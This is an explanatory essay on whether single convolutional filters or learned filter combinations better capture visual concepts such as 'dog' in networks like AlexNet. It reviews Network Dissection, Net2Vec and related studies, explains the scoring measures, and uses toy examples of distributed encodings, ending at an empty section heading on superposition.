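# Probe capacity and the comparison of single filters with filter combinations in vision networks

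## Filters, visual concepts and the scores that link them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to recognise what is in an image. Each of its layers contains filters, which are small sets of learned weights that respond strongly to some patches of an image and weakly to others. Researchers often try to match the filters of a trained network to concepts. A concept is a visual category with a human label, such as "dog", "wheel", "striped" or "red". Researchers can search a layer for the single filter whose responses best follow a concept, or they can train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the responses of many filters in the frozen network. The probe usually predicts better, but this advantage is harder to interpret than it seems.

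Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, examined AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. Unit 176, one of the stronger dog filters in that layer, scores 0.19 on dogs in the paper's supplementary materials, where 1 would mean that the filter marks out exactly the dogs. The same filter scores 0.17 on cats and 0.20 on sheep. A weighted sum of all 256 filters, with weights trained on labelled images, outlines dogs better than unit 176 alone.

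One explanation is that the network uses a distributed encoding, spreading "dog" over many filters so that each carries only a piece of it. Another is that 256 adjustable weights can fit more than one weight can, whatever the filters respond to. Both explanations predict that the combination will beat the single filter, so we cannot use the score gap (the combination's score minus the single filter's) to choose between them until we know how each score is produced.

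### Filters and activation maps

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) describes how filters produce responses. A layer slides each of its filters over the previous layer's output and, in most networks, then sets negative results to zero. This gives each filter a grid of numbers, its activation map, in which each number is the filter's response at one position. The region of the original image that determines a response is its receptive field. Deeper layers have larger receptive fields and coarser maps. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 × 13 map, so one photograph yields 43,264 numbers.

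To check whether those numbers correspond to dogs, a researcher needs images with the dogs marked, a rule for when a filter counts as active, and a way to scale the 13 × 13 grid up to the size of the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) supplied all three, and most later comparisons of single filters with combinations start from its method.

### Broden, a dataset with labels for pixels

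The images come from Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections and merged their labels so that each class corresponds to an English word. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes ("kitchen") and textures ("striped") cover the whole image, and a program assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names.

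*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197 classes. It counts 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

The number of examples varies widely between concepts. An average object class has 491 images and an average scene class 38, and Bau and colleagues included any label with at least 10. A probe with 256 weights and a few dozen positive examples can easily learn accidental features of those images. Only 682 of the concepts that Fong and Vedaldi tested have pixel labels; for the rest, they could test only whether the concept occurs in an image, not where.

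### How Network Dissection scores a filter

Without any further training, Network Dissection treats each filter as if it were already a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to a concept. The procedure for one filter is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's activation map.
2. Pool the filter's activations over all images and all positions, and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. This value is the filter's threshold. In conv5, with 169 cells to an image, the top 0.5% works out at less than one cell per image on average.
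3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest cells.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the filter's mask.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the label, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Sum each count over the images and divide the first sum by the second.

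The result is the intersection over union (IoU) of that filter with that concept. In the last step, an image counts only if it has at least one label from the concept's category, because the source collections did not all label the same things.

Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If a filter passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep the one with the highest IoU, so they find the best concept for each filter. The score gap instead requires finding the best filter for each concept, as Fong and Vedaldi do.

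*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the IoU cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. If a concept covers 1% of the image area, a filter that fired at random on 0.5% of the area would get an IoU of about 0.003, so 0.04 is roughly twelve times what chance would give. It is still far from a good outline of the object, although even a perfectly placed filter could not pass 0.5 in this example, because the fixed threshold lets it mark only half as much area as the concept fills. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

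Real IoU scores fall in the lower part of the scale. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* has a project page where the matches chosen for display, for house, dog, train, plant and airplane, score from 0.06 to 0.29. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists unit-by-unit results for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Only 102 of the network's 256 conv5 filters reach the 0.04 cut-off, and a filter whose best match is "dog" scores 0.02. Unit 176, at 0.19, is therefore a fairly good dog filter by the standards of the field.

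### IoU, average precision and balanced accuracy

Suppose the dogs in a picture cover 1,000 pixels and the filter's mask covers 500, of which 240 lie on a dog. The intersection is 240 and the union is 1,000 + 500 − 240 = 1,260, so the IoU is 240/1,260, or 0.19. Nearly half of the mask is on a dog, and it covers about a quarter of the dog pixels. Suppose the filter does not fire at all in a second picture, where a dog covers 400 pixels. Network Dissection pools the pixels from both pictures, which gives 240/1,660, or 0.14, while averaging the two pictures' scores would give 0.10. Pooling gives large objects more weight than small ones, and the pooled score does not show how many pictures the filter missed entirely.

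IoU penalises labels that are too narrow as well as labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary unit that is active only on the dogs and the cat. Counted over whole pictures, the unit's IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". A score computed only on the pictures where the unit is active would give "animal" a perfect score too. A middling single-filter IoU for "dog" can therefore mean that the filter follows a neighbouring or wider category quite closely.

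Average precision suits tasks where the model ranks candidates, and it requires no threshold. To calculate it for a filter or probe, we sort the images by its output, highest first. At each image that contains the concept, we compute the fraction of images so far that contain it, then average these fractions. If four pictures come out in the order dog, no dog, dog, no dog, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied the measure to regions instead of whole images. They treated each peak in a filter's activation map as a candidate detection of an object part, ranked detections by peak height, and counted a detection as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the true one. They scored sets of filters the same way, using the union of the filters' detections.

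Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on images with the concept and its accuracy on images without it. This prevents a probe from scoring well by always predicting that a rare concept is absent. If 100 pictures in 10,000 contain a dog, a probe that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. Fong and Vedaldi get the same effect by computing ordinary accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

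The three measures can give the same probe very different scores. Suppose a probe recognises 90 of the 100 dog pictures and correctly rejects 90% of the other 9,900. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but it also raises 990 false alarms, so only about 8% of the pictures it marks as dogs contain a dog, and its average precision may well be poor. A score gap of 0.1 in one measure does not reliably indicate the size of the gap in another.

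Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by replacing the correct concept labels with ones that were too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, but not plain accuracy. Their definition of a "unit" covers both a single channel and a linear combination of filters, so the same measure can score both.

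### The linear probe, and the single filter as a special case

The usual probe is linear. To predict whether an image x contains a dog, Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's activation map over its positions, which leaves one number per filter, a₁(x) to a₂₅₆(x). The probe then computes

p(x) = σ(b + w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆(x))

where the w's are weights, b is a constant (the bias) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's answer is "dog" when p(x) exceeds ½. Training adjusts the weights and the bias, 257 numbers in all, to make the right answers more probable on labelled images. The network itself stays as it was.

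For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi compute the weighted sum at every position of the map, without the bias. They replace each filter's average activation with 1 where the filter exceeds its Network Dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. The predicted mask is the area where σ of the weighted sum exceeds ½.

A single filter is the same probe with one non-zero weight. If the weight of unit 176 is 1 and all the others are 0, the sum is 1 where unit 176 fires and 0 everywhere else. σ turns these values into 0.73 and 0.5, so the area above ½ is exactly where unit 176 fires. Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold before enlarging the map, while Network Dissection applies it afterwards, so their masks can differ a little at the edges. In the classification version, the weight and the bias only set how high the filter's average activation must be for a "yes". A positive weight doesn't change the order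 of the images, so it doesn't change average precision.

The full probe can reproduce any single-filter probe by setting its other weights to zero. So on the training images, the best setting of its 256 weights can never do worse than the best single weight, as measured by the loss that training minimises. This holds even if the network's weights or the labels are random, so a score gap on the training images is to be expected whatever the network has learned.

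There is more than one way to pick the single filter. For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi mainly use the filter with the highest IoU on the training images. For classification, they fit a probe with all 256 weights, keep the filter whose weight is largest in absolute value, and refit the probe with that filter alone. When they also used the classification method for segmentation, it picked a different filter in a few cases.

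### Why the scores come from held-out images

Held-out images are images not used to choose the filter or fit the weights. On these images, a combination is no longer guaranteed to score at least as well as a single filter. It can score lower if it has overfit its training images, and in *Net2Vec* this happens for some concepts.

A single filter should also be scored on separate images, because choosing the best of 256 filters is itself a way of fitting. Suppose a concept has ten test images, five with the concept and five without, and 256 useless filters guess at random, independently of each other. Each filter has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, so two or three of them should score 90% or better by luck. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating on different images from those used to match the unit to the concept. Bau and colleagues made no such split, but Fong and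 Vedaldi chose the best filter on training images and reported its score on validation images.

In their supplement, the conv5 filter with the highest training IoU for "bird feeder" has a validation IoU of 0.0000. Another conv5 filter, chosen as the best for dozens of concepts in the classification task, has an accuracy of 1.00 on "golf course" and 0.17 on "shipyard", far below chance. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the perfect scores to concepts with very few examples, and the very low ones probably have the same cause. Holding images out removes the larger probe's built-in advantage, but with only a handful of validation images, the score for any one concept is still very noisy, and so is the gap between the two probes.

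## The studies in which filter combinations beat single filters

Three papers from the years when AlexNet was the standard network for interpretability research found that combinations of filters usually score higher than single filters. The networks they studied are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies apply the same methods to newer networks. All three papers also interpret the higher score as a sign that the network spreads concepts over many filters.

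### Ranked subsets of filters for whole objects

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, asked whether AlexNet contains "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond to one specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else, so ranking pictures by its response would give a high average precision (AP). The ten pictures that activate a filter most are not enough to identify a grandmother cell, because a filter whose top ten pictures are all cats may respond weakly to most other cats.

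Agrawal and his co-authors tested AlexNet's conv5 filters on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around objects of 20 classes. They passed each box through the network and kept only the highest value in each filter's map, which gave 256 numbers per box. They then computed the average precision of each filter for each class. For most classes, even the best filters lost precision quickly as they picked up more of the objects. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a filter resembling a grandmother cell.

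To find out how many filters a class needs, they used the following procedure.

1. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on all 256 filters. An SVM is a linear probe whose training looks for the widest margin between boxes with the class and boxes without it.
2. Rank the filters by the absolute size of their weights.
3. Keep the top k filters and train a new SVM on those alone. Do this for 17 values of k from 1 to 256.
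4. Find the smallest k that reaches 50% of the AP of the full SVM, and the smallest that reaches 90%.

These are the results for six of the classes, in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet:

| Class | Filters for 50% of the full AP | Filters for 90% of the full AP |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90%. This fits the version of AlexNet they trained further on VOC, where 11 of the 20 classes fall in that range. In the ImageNet-only version, eight classes fall in that range and nine need more. Agrawal and colleagues tested no filter counts between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100, so "100" for cows means 80 filters were too few and 100 were enough.

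The counts are probably too high. Ranking filters by their weight in the full SVM doesn't necessarily give the best set of k filters, and a better set might reach 90% with fewer. Each filter's weight depends on the other 255, so if two filters respond to nearly the same thing, the SVM can split the weight between them, and both then drop in the ranking.

Some of the counted filters may not represent any part of the concept. A filter that responds to sheep can help recognise cows if the SVM gives it a negative weight, since a strong response then counts against "cow". It ranks high because the ranking ignores the sign of the weight. People are by far the most common objects in VOC, so the SVM can estimate the weights for "person" more reliably than those for "cow" or "sofa". Some of the contrast between these classes may come from the number of examples.

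Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 highest-ranked filters of each class with those of every other class. Two random sets of 50 filters out of 256 would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The researchers found little overlap between classes, though related classes shared more, and took this as further evidence of a distributed representation. That inference seems weak, because the overlap would also be small if each class had a few filters of its own.

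### A genetic algorithm for object parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues studied parts of objects, such as a bicycle's wheel or a cow's head, in a setup that made the task considerably easier for single filters. They used an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection and 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes in the PASCAL-Part dataset. For each part, they showed the network only boxes containing the right kind of object, so a filter for cow heads was never tested on boxes around cars.

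They also corrected the part locations given by the filters. The receptive field of a layer 5 filter covers most of the object, so a peak in its map locates a part only roughly. For each filter-part pair, they trained a small regression that moves and resizes the box around each peak. This raised the mean AP of the best single filter in layer 5 from 6.1 to 19.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The combinations came from a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. It starts with 200 random sets of about five filters each and scores every set by the AP of its pooled detections. It then favours the highest-scoring sets, mixes them with each other and adds or drops filters at random. After 100 rounds, the best set becomes the combination for that part. The filters have no weights, so each one is either included or left out.

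| AlexNet layer | Filters in the layer | Mean AP, best single filter | Mean AP, chosen set | Average size of chosen set | Mean AP, all filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 384 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 384 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 256 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

In layer 5, the chosen sets scored 5.2 points higher than the best single filter. As a baseline, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the same number of filters for each part but picked those with the highest individual APs. These sets scored 18.8, slightly less than the best single filter. All 256 filters together scored only 9.2, because every filter adds its own false detections and there are no weights to reduce its contribution.

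The gain from combining filters varies widely between parts. In layer 5, the best single filter for cow heads has an AP of 24.6, and a set of 34 filters reaches 41.7. For the heads of people, the best filter has an AP of 58.2, and the search returned only that filter. The size of a set doesn't reliably show how many filters a part needs. In layer 2, the search ended with 45 filters for the cow's torso, but they did no better than the best single filter.

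The search and the final scores appear to use the same images. Gonzalez-Garcia and his co-authors name only the "train" subset of PASCAL-Part for both, and the network had trained on these images too. They chose this setting to give parts the best chance of showing up, but it means that the algorithm maximised the same number that the table reports. Since a set may hold just one filter, the best possible set can't score lower than the best filter. Their finding that the chosen set always matches or beats the best filter would therefore hold whatever the filters responded to.

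The size of the gain is more informative, but the search has probably inflated it. For each part, the algorithm scored up to 20,000 sets (200 in each of 100 rounds), while the best single filter came from only 256 candidates. Ten runs for car wheels, each with a different random start, reached almost the same AP (mean 39.42, standard deviation 0.03). So the search is reliable, but all ten runs used the same images.

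Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary filters. They argue that the individually best filters often respond to the same view of a part, while the algorithm finds filters that cover different views. Of the filters it chose, 57% were not among the individually best ones. The explanation is plausible, and their example pictures of car wheels fit it. But a search that overfit the training images would also beat the baseline. Scoring the chosen sets on images outside the "train" subset would distinguish the two explanations.

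### Learned weights for more than a thousand concepts

Fong and Vedaldi covered far more concepts and kept training and validation images apart. They tested 1,189 concepts for classification and 682 for segmentation, in all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. On average, the learned combination beat the best single filter in every layer and on both tasks. The largest gains were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. This is the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter on validation images:

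| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi say that the combination loses for around 10% of concepts. For segmentation in conv5, it is nearly a quarter.

The conv1 results are a reason to interpret score gaps with care. A conv1 filter in AlexNet sees a patch of only 11 × 11 pixels, too small to show a dog or a house, and a weighted sum of conv1 filters at one position sees the same patch. Yet the combination does at least as well as the best filter for 91.6% of concepts in the segmentation task, a higher share than in any deeper layer. Colours are an exception, since a small patch is enough to recognise them. For most objects, the extra score in conv1 must come from colours and edges that tend to appear where the object is.

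The combinations lost mostly on concepts with few examples. In the conv5 classification task, Fong and Vedaldi counted 133 concepts on which the combination lost. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and only one had 100 or more. This is good evidence that, with enough data, the combination's advantage in classification holds on new images. In segmentation, the concepts on which the combination lost either had few examples or were very small, covering on average less than 1% of the image. In conv5, that is fewer than two of the 169 cells.

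They also varied the number of filters, using the same kind of ranking by weight as Agrawal. In classification, performance levelled off at about 50 filters for most categories of concept and at about 15 for scenes. In segmentation, the score peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, it then fell as the number of filters increased.

The network's activations cannot be the reason for this fall, since the extra weights could have stayed at zero. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that training becomes less stable with more weights to learn. The number of filters at the peak therefore depends partly on how they trained the probe, and the score of the full combination may be too low for these categories.

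Fong and Vedaldi's supplementary results vary across the 20 VOC classes. Segmentation scores for aeroplanes and sofas keep improving as filters are added. Scores for birds and cows peak at a small number of filters and then get slightly worse, while those for television monitors get much worse. Scores for bottles and chairs are low and decline after a single filter, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to overfitting and to images that come from more than one source dataset.

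The result for cows is very different from the 100 filters that Agrawal and colleagues needed. The tasks also differ. Telling a box with a cow from other boxes requires ruling out horses and sheep, while Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation scores use only images that contain a cow. The number of filters needed for a concept depends on the task and the score as well as the network.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on five AlexNets trained by self-supervision (without human labels), including one that learned by tracking things in video and another that learned from sound. In these networks, combinations scored 5 to 6 times as high as single filters, compared with 2 to 4 times in networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks encode the concepts in a more distributed way.

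A ratio is hard to interpret when the single filter scores close to zero. One network can have a larger ratio than another but a smaller gap between the two scores. As an invented example, suppose the best filter has an IoU of 0.02 in a self-supervised network and the combination has 0.11. The ratio is 5.5 and the gap is 0.09. If the scores in a network trained with labels are 0.08 and 0.24, the ratio is only 3, but the gap is 0.16. The finding does support the narrower claim that single filters match human categories less well in networks trained without human labels.

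### Vision transformers, CLIP and DINO

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch through their layers. Each position in such a list, or in the small networks inside the layers, is a neuron and plays the role of a filter in AlexNet. Few studies of these models seem to compare the best neuron directly with a dense probe (one that uses all neurons), and most of the evidence is indirect.

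Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. A dense linear probe on the output of its last layer classified 83.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, with 1,000 classes to choose from. They also checked whether any of the 61,440 neurons across the model's 40 layers matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from narrow to broad.

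For each neuron, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains every ImageNet class on which the neuron activates. The neuron's coverage is the share of that category's classes on which it activates. If a neuron activates on six of the ten classes in a category, its coverage is 0.6. If it also activates on one kind of truck, the smallest category that contains all seven classes is very broad, and the coverage drops close to zero. A neuron that activates on a single class has a coverage of 1 by definition.

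None of the 61,440 neurons had a coverage above 0.75, so none activated on only one class. The measure is strict, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can disqualify an otherwise coherent unit. It also considers only which classes activate a neuron, not how strongly, so a neuron with weak responses to many classes could fail even if its strongest responses picked out one class well. The result is consistent with a large gap between the best neuron and a dense probe, but it does not measure that gap.

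There is some evidence that single neurons can detect concepts well. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label each neuron in a vision model and scores the match by AUC, the chance that a random picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it. Its examples include neurons with an AUC of 0.99 for "king penguin" and "cocker spaniel", although the match for "organ" scores 0.52, close to guessing.

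Like balanced accuracy, AUC can be high for a rare concept while average precision is low. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show king penguins, an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, roughly 500 other pictures activate the neuron more than a penguin picture does. The method also starts from the neuron, as Network Dissection does, so it can find an excellent penguin neuron in a network that has no good neuron for "dog".

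*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, and the similar model SigLIP. It finds that their neurons are less monosemantic, meaning less tied to a single kind of picture, than units learned by a sparse autoencoder. This again suggests that single neurons in these models often mix concepts. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) makes a more direct comparison, with one filter, 16 filters and all filters as baselines in six networks, three of which use transformers. The advantage of filter combinations in AlexNet probably carries over to transformers, but its size there is uncertain.

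### From a higher score to a distributed encoding

Agrawal, Gonzalez-Garcia, Fong and Vedaldi all find that several filters score better than one, and use this to support a claim about how the network represents concepts. They do not spell out the steps, but the argument can be put as follows.

1. The combination scores higher than the best single filter on held-out images.
2. The probe adds nothing of its own. Its score reflects what the activations contain, whatever else its weights could have fitted.
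3. The comparison is like for like. The single filter has had the same data and the same chance to fit as the combination.
4. The extra score comes from the concept, and other things that tend to appear with it in pictures do not explain it.
5. Therefore the network has a distributed encoding of the concept.

**The gap on held-out images.** Fong and Vedaldi come closest to establishing premise 1, at least for concepts with 100 or more examples. In their detection experiments, Agrawal and colleagues trained on one part of VOC and tested on another, and they presumably did the same in their experiment with filter subsets. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues leave the premise open because they appear to have scored their filter sets on the same images they used to choose those sets.

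None of the three studies tests premise 2. Held-out images can reveal that a probe has memorised its training images, but not that it has built a concept from simpler features the network never combined. This seems to have happened in the conv1 results. A weighted sum of edge and colour filters can mark dogs better than any one of those filters, even if AlexNet has no representation of dogs in its first layer.

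Later work often takes premise 2 for granted. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* fits a separate set of weights to each labelled object and states that the simplicity of the linear model "minimizes the risk of overfitting". Other researchers expect the probe to have an advantage. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a physics model rather than a vision model, compares single units of a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe on 256 dimensions. The probe predicted one quantity with an AUC of 0.925, while no single unit passed the study's tests for it. The paper treats this gap as expected, since the probe trains on the labels and can use all 256 dimensions, and does not infer from it that the model spreads the quantity over many units.

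Each study treats the single filter differently from the combination. Agrawal and colleagues use the filter with the largest weight in the full SVM as their single filter, but another filter might do better alone. In Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation task, a fixed threshold leaves the best filter inactive on many images that contain the concept, while the combination can still use other filters.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pool the detections of combined filters without weights, but they fit a box regression for each filter and part. Each regression predicts four numbers from 11 inputs, so it has 44 weights. For each part, a single filter therefore has 44 fitted weights, and a set of 19 filters has 836.

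Premise 4, which concerns whether a filter responds to the concept or its surroundings, is better supported in the two studies that use object boxes, because a box leaves out most of the background. A filter that responds to grass is then less likely to be mistaken for a cow filter. Within the boxes, filters for other classes can still raise the score through negative weights, so the premise is not fully secure there either.

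Fong and Vedaldi classify whole pictures, which makes it easier for an object's surroundings to help, and their analysis suggests that the surroundings do help. The weights that the classification probes learned for outdoor animals (sheep, cow and horse) form one group, and the weights for indoor animals (cat and dog) form another. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the classification weights are more sensitive to context than the segmentation weights. A field is useful evidence for a probe that decides whether a picture contains a cow, so part of the gap between filter combinations and single filters may come from filters that respond to fields.

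Segmentation weights are also sensitive to an object's surroundings. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured the IoU of learned filter combinations, averaged over seven networks. For aeroplanes, the IoU was 19.9% lower against indoor backgrounds than against arbitrary ones, and 11.3% higher against fields. The probe may have learned where objects usually appear, but bicycles scored 11.6% higher against water and only 0.3% higher on roads, so a plain background probably helps as well. Single filters may also do worse against some backgrounds, in which case the gap between their IoU and that of the combinations could stay the same.

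Some evidence supports premise 4. Fong and Vedaldi checked whether filters with a high IoU for a concept also receive large positive weights in the combination. In conv5, the correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the segmentation concepts, as we would expect if the combination draws on filters that respond to the concept. But with 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough to be significant at the level they used, so much of the weight could still lie on filters that have little to do with the concept.

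Fong and Vedaldi also give an argument that doesn't depend on scores. A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which concepts those are. The network could still have a filter for dogs and use combinations for rarer things. The argument also assumes that the network needs to represent all those concepts, but AlexNet only has to tell its 1,000 classes apart.

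Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers quite different arrangements. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pool the detections of several wheel filters, each filter may be a good detector for wheels seen from one angle, and any one can mark a wheel without the others. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, call a code distributed when no single feature tells the classes apart but a group of features together does.

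## What it means for a concept to be distributed across filters

Fong and Vedaldi ask whether a filter fully encodes a concept without help from other filters, and whether it responds only to that concept. A filter can pass one test and fail the other, and a combination of filters can outperform a single filter for several unrelated reasons. Six toy examples help separate these reasons. In every example except superposition, where a layer holds more features than it has filters, half of the pictures contain the concept, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

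### Noisy copies of the same signal

Suppose several filters respond to dogs. Each filter's response is 1 when the picture contains a dog and 0 when it doesn't, plus a random error. The errors are independent across filters and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

With one filter, the best rule is to answer "dog" when the response exceeds ½. This rule fails only when the error is more than half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

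If a probe adds up n filters, the total averages 0 without a dog and n with one. Because the variances of independent errors add, the total has a standard deviation of √n. The two averages are then n/√n = √n standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of Φ(√n/2).

| Filters added up | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% |
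| 2 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 16 | 4 | 98% |

A probe that reads sixteen filters scores 29 points higher than a probe that reads one, even though every filter responds only to dogs. The larger probe averages out the filters' errors, as someone might by reading sixteen imprecise thermometers instead of one. The gain doesn't come from overfitting, because the probe gives every filter the same weight and would do equally well on new pictures.

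The errors of real filters are unlikely to be independent, because poor light or an odd pose affects many filters at once. If the errors of each pair of filters have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total is n + n(n − 1)/2, or 136 for sixteen filters. The averages are then 16/√136 = 1.37 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is 75%. Adding more such filters would not raise the accuracy above 76%. The gap depends on both how much error the filters share and how many there are.

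### Subtypes of a concept

In a hypothetical set of 200 pictures, 50 show cars from the side, 50 show cars from the front, and 100 contain no cars. One filter outputs 1 for every car seen from the side, another outputs 1 for every car seen from the front, and each outputs 0 for all other pictures. Either filter alone detects 50 cars and correctly rejects the 100 pictures without cars, so its accuracy is 75%. A probe that adds the two outputs and classifies a picture as a car when the sum exceeds ½ is correct on all 200. If the cars were split evenly into ten subtypes, each with its own filter, the best single filter would reach only 55%.

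Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain their own score gap in this way, by filters that cover different views of a part.

A linear probe can also outscore the best single neuron under a local code, neuroscientists' term for the opposite of a distributed code. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) in which a network is shown four shapes in four colours and has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A red square activates only the "red square" neuron. A linear probe can predict "red" perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, while the best single neuron detects only a quarter of the red shapes (a balanced accuracy of 62.5%). Olah nevertheless thinks the network has no "red" feature.

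The same doubt applies to the car filters. If no later step in the network treats side views and front views alike, "car" may exist only in the dataset's labels. Dogs are a realistic example, because ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dog breeds but none for dogs in general. A network could learn a filter for each of several breeds, and a probe for "dog" would then add up their activations.

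### Directions between the filter axes

The responses of a layer with two filters can be drawn as a point on a plane, with one axis for each filter. A concept may lie along a direction between the axes. Suppose that filter 1 responds with dog + stripes and filter 2 with dog − stripes, where "dog" and "stripes" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. (These are the responses before the network sets negative values to zero.)

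| Picture | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog in a striped coat | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold on either filter alone gets at most three of the four kinds of picture right, so its accuracy is at most 75% if the kinds are equally common. Half the sum of the two filters equals "dog" exactly, so the probe scores 100%.

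Olah calls this kind of distributed representation trivial because it is only a rotated version of a code with one neuron for each feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model) to explain why the rotation may not matter. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse leaves the model's behavior unchanged but gives every coordinate a different meaning.

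A change of basis can create a gap between the scores of the best single coordinate and the best linear probe, even when the network's behaviour stays the same. With "dog" on one axis and "stripes" on the other, a single coordinate scores 100%. After the axes change to dog + stripes and dog − stripes, the best coordinate scores 75%. The best linear probe still scores 100%, because its weights can undo the change.

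AlexNet's convolutional layers do not allow this trick, because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each filter. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the filter axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. Transformers largely apply no such step to the vectors they pass from layer to layer, so the score of the best single coordinate in those vectors and the gap both depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of axes.

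Experiments on vision networks suggest that filter axes are only somewhat special. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) summarises earlier findings that random directions can carry meaning, as filter axes can, and that rotating the axes makes them less interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automated index of interpretability and found directions between the axes that scored higher than individual units. It presents this as a test of the superposition hypothesis, but a rotated code without superposition would give the same result.

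### Superposition

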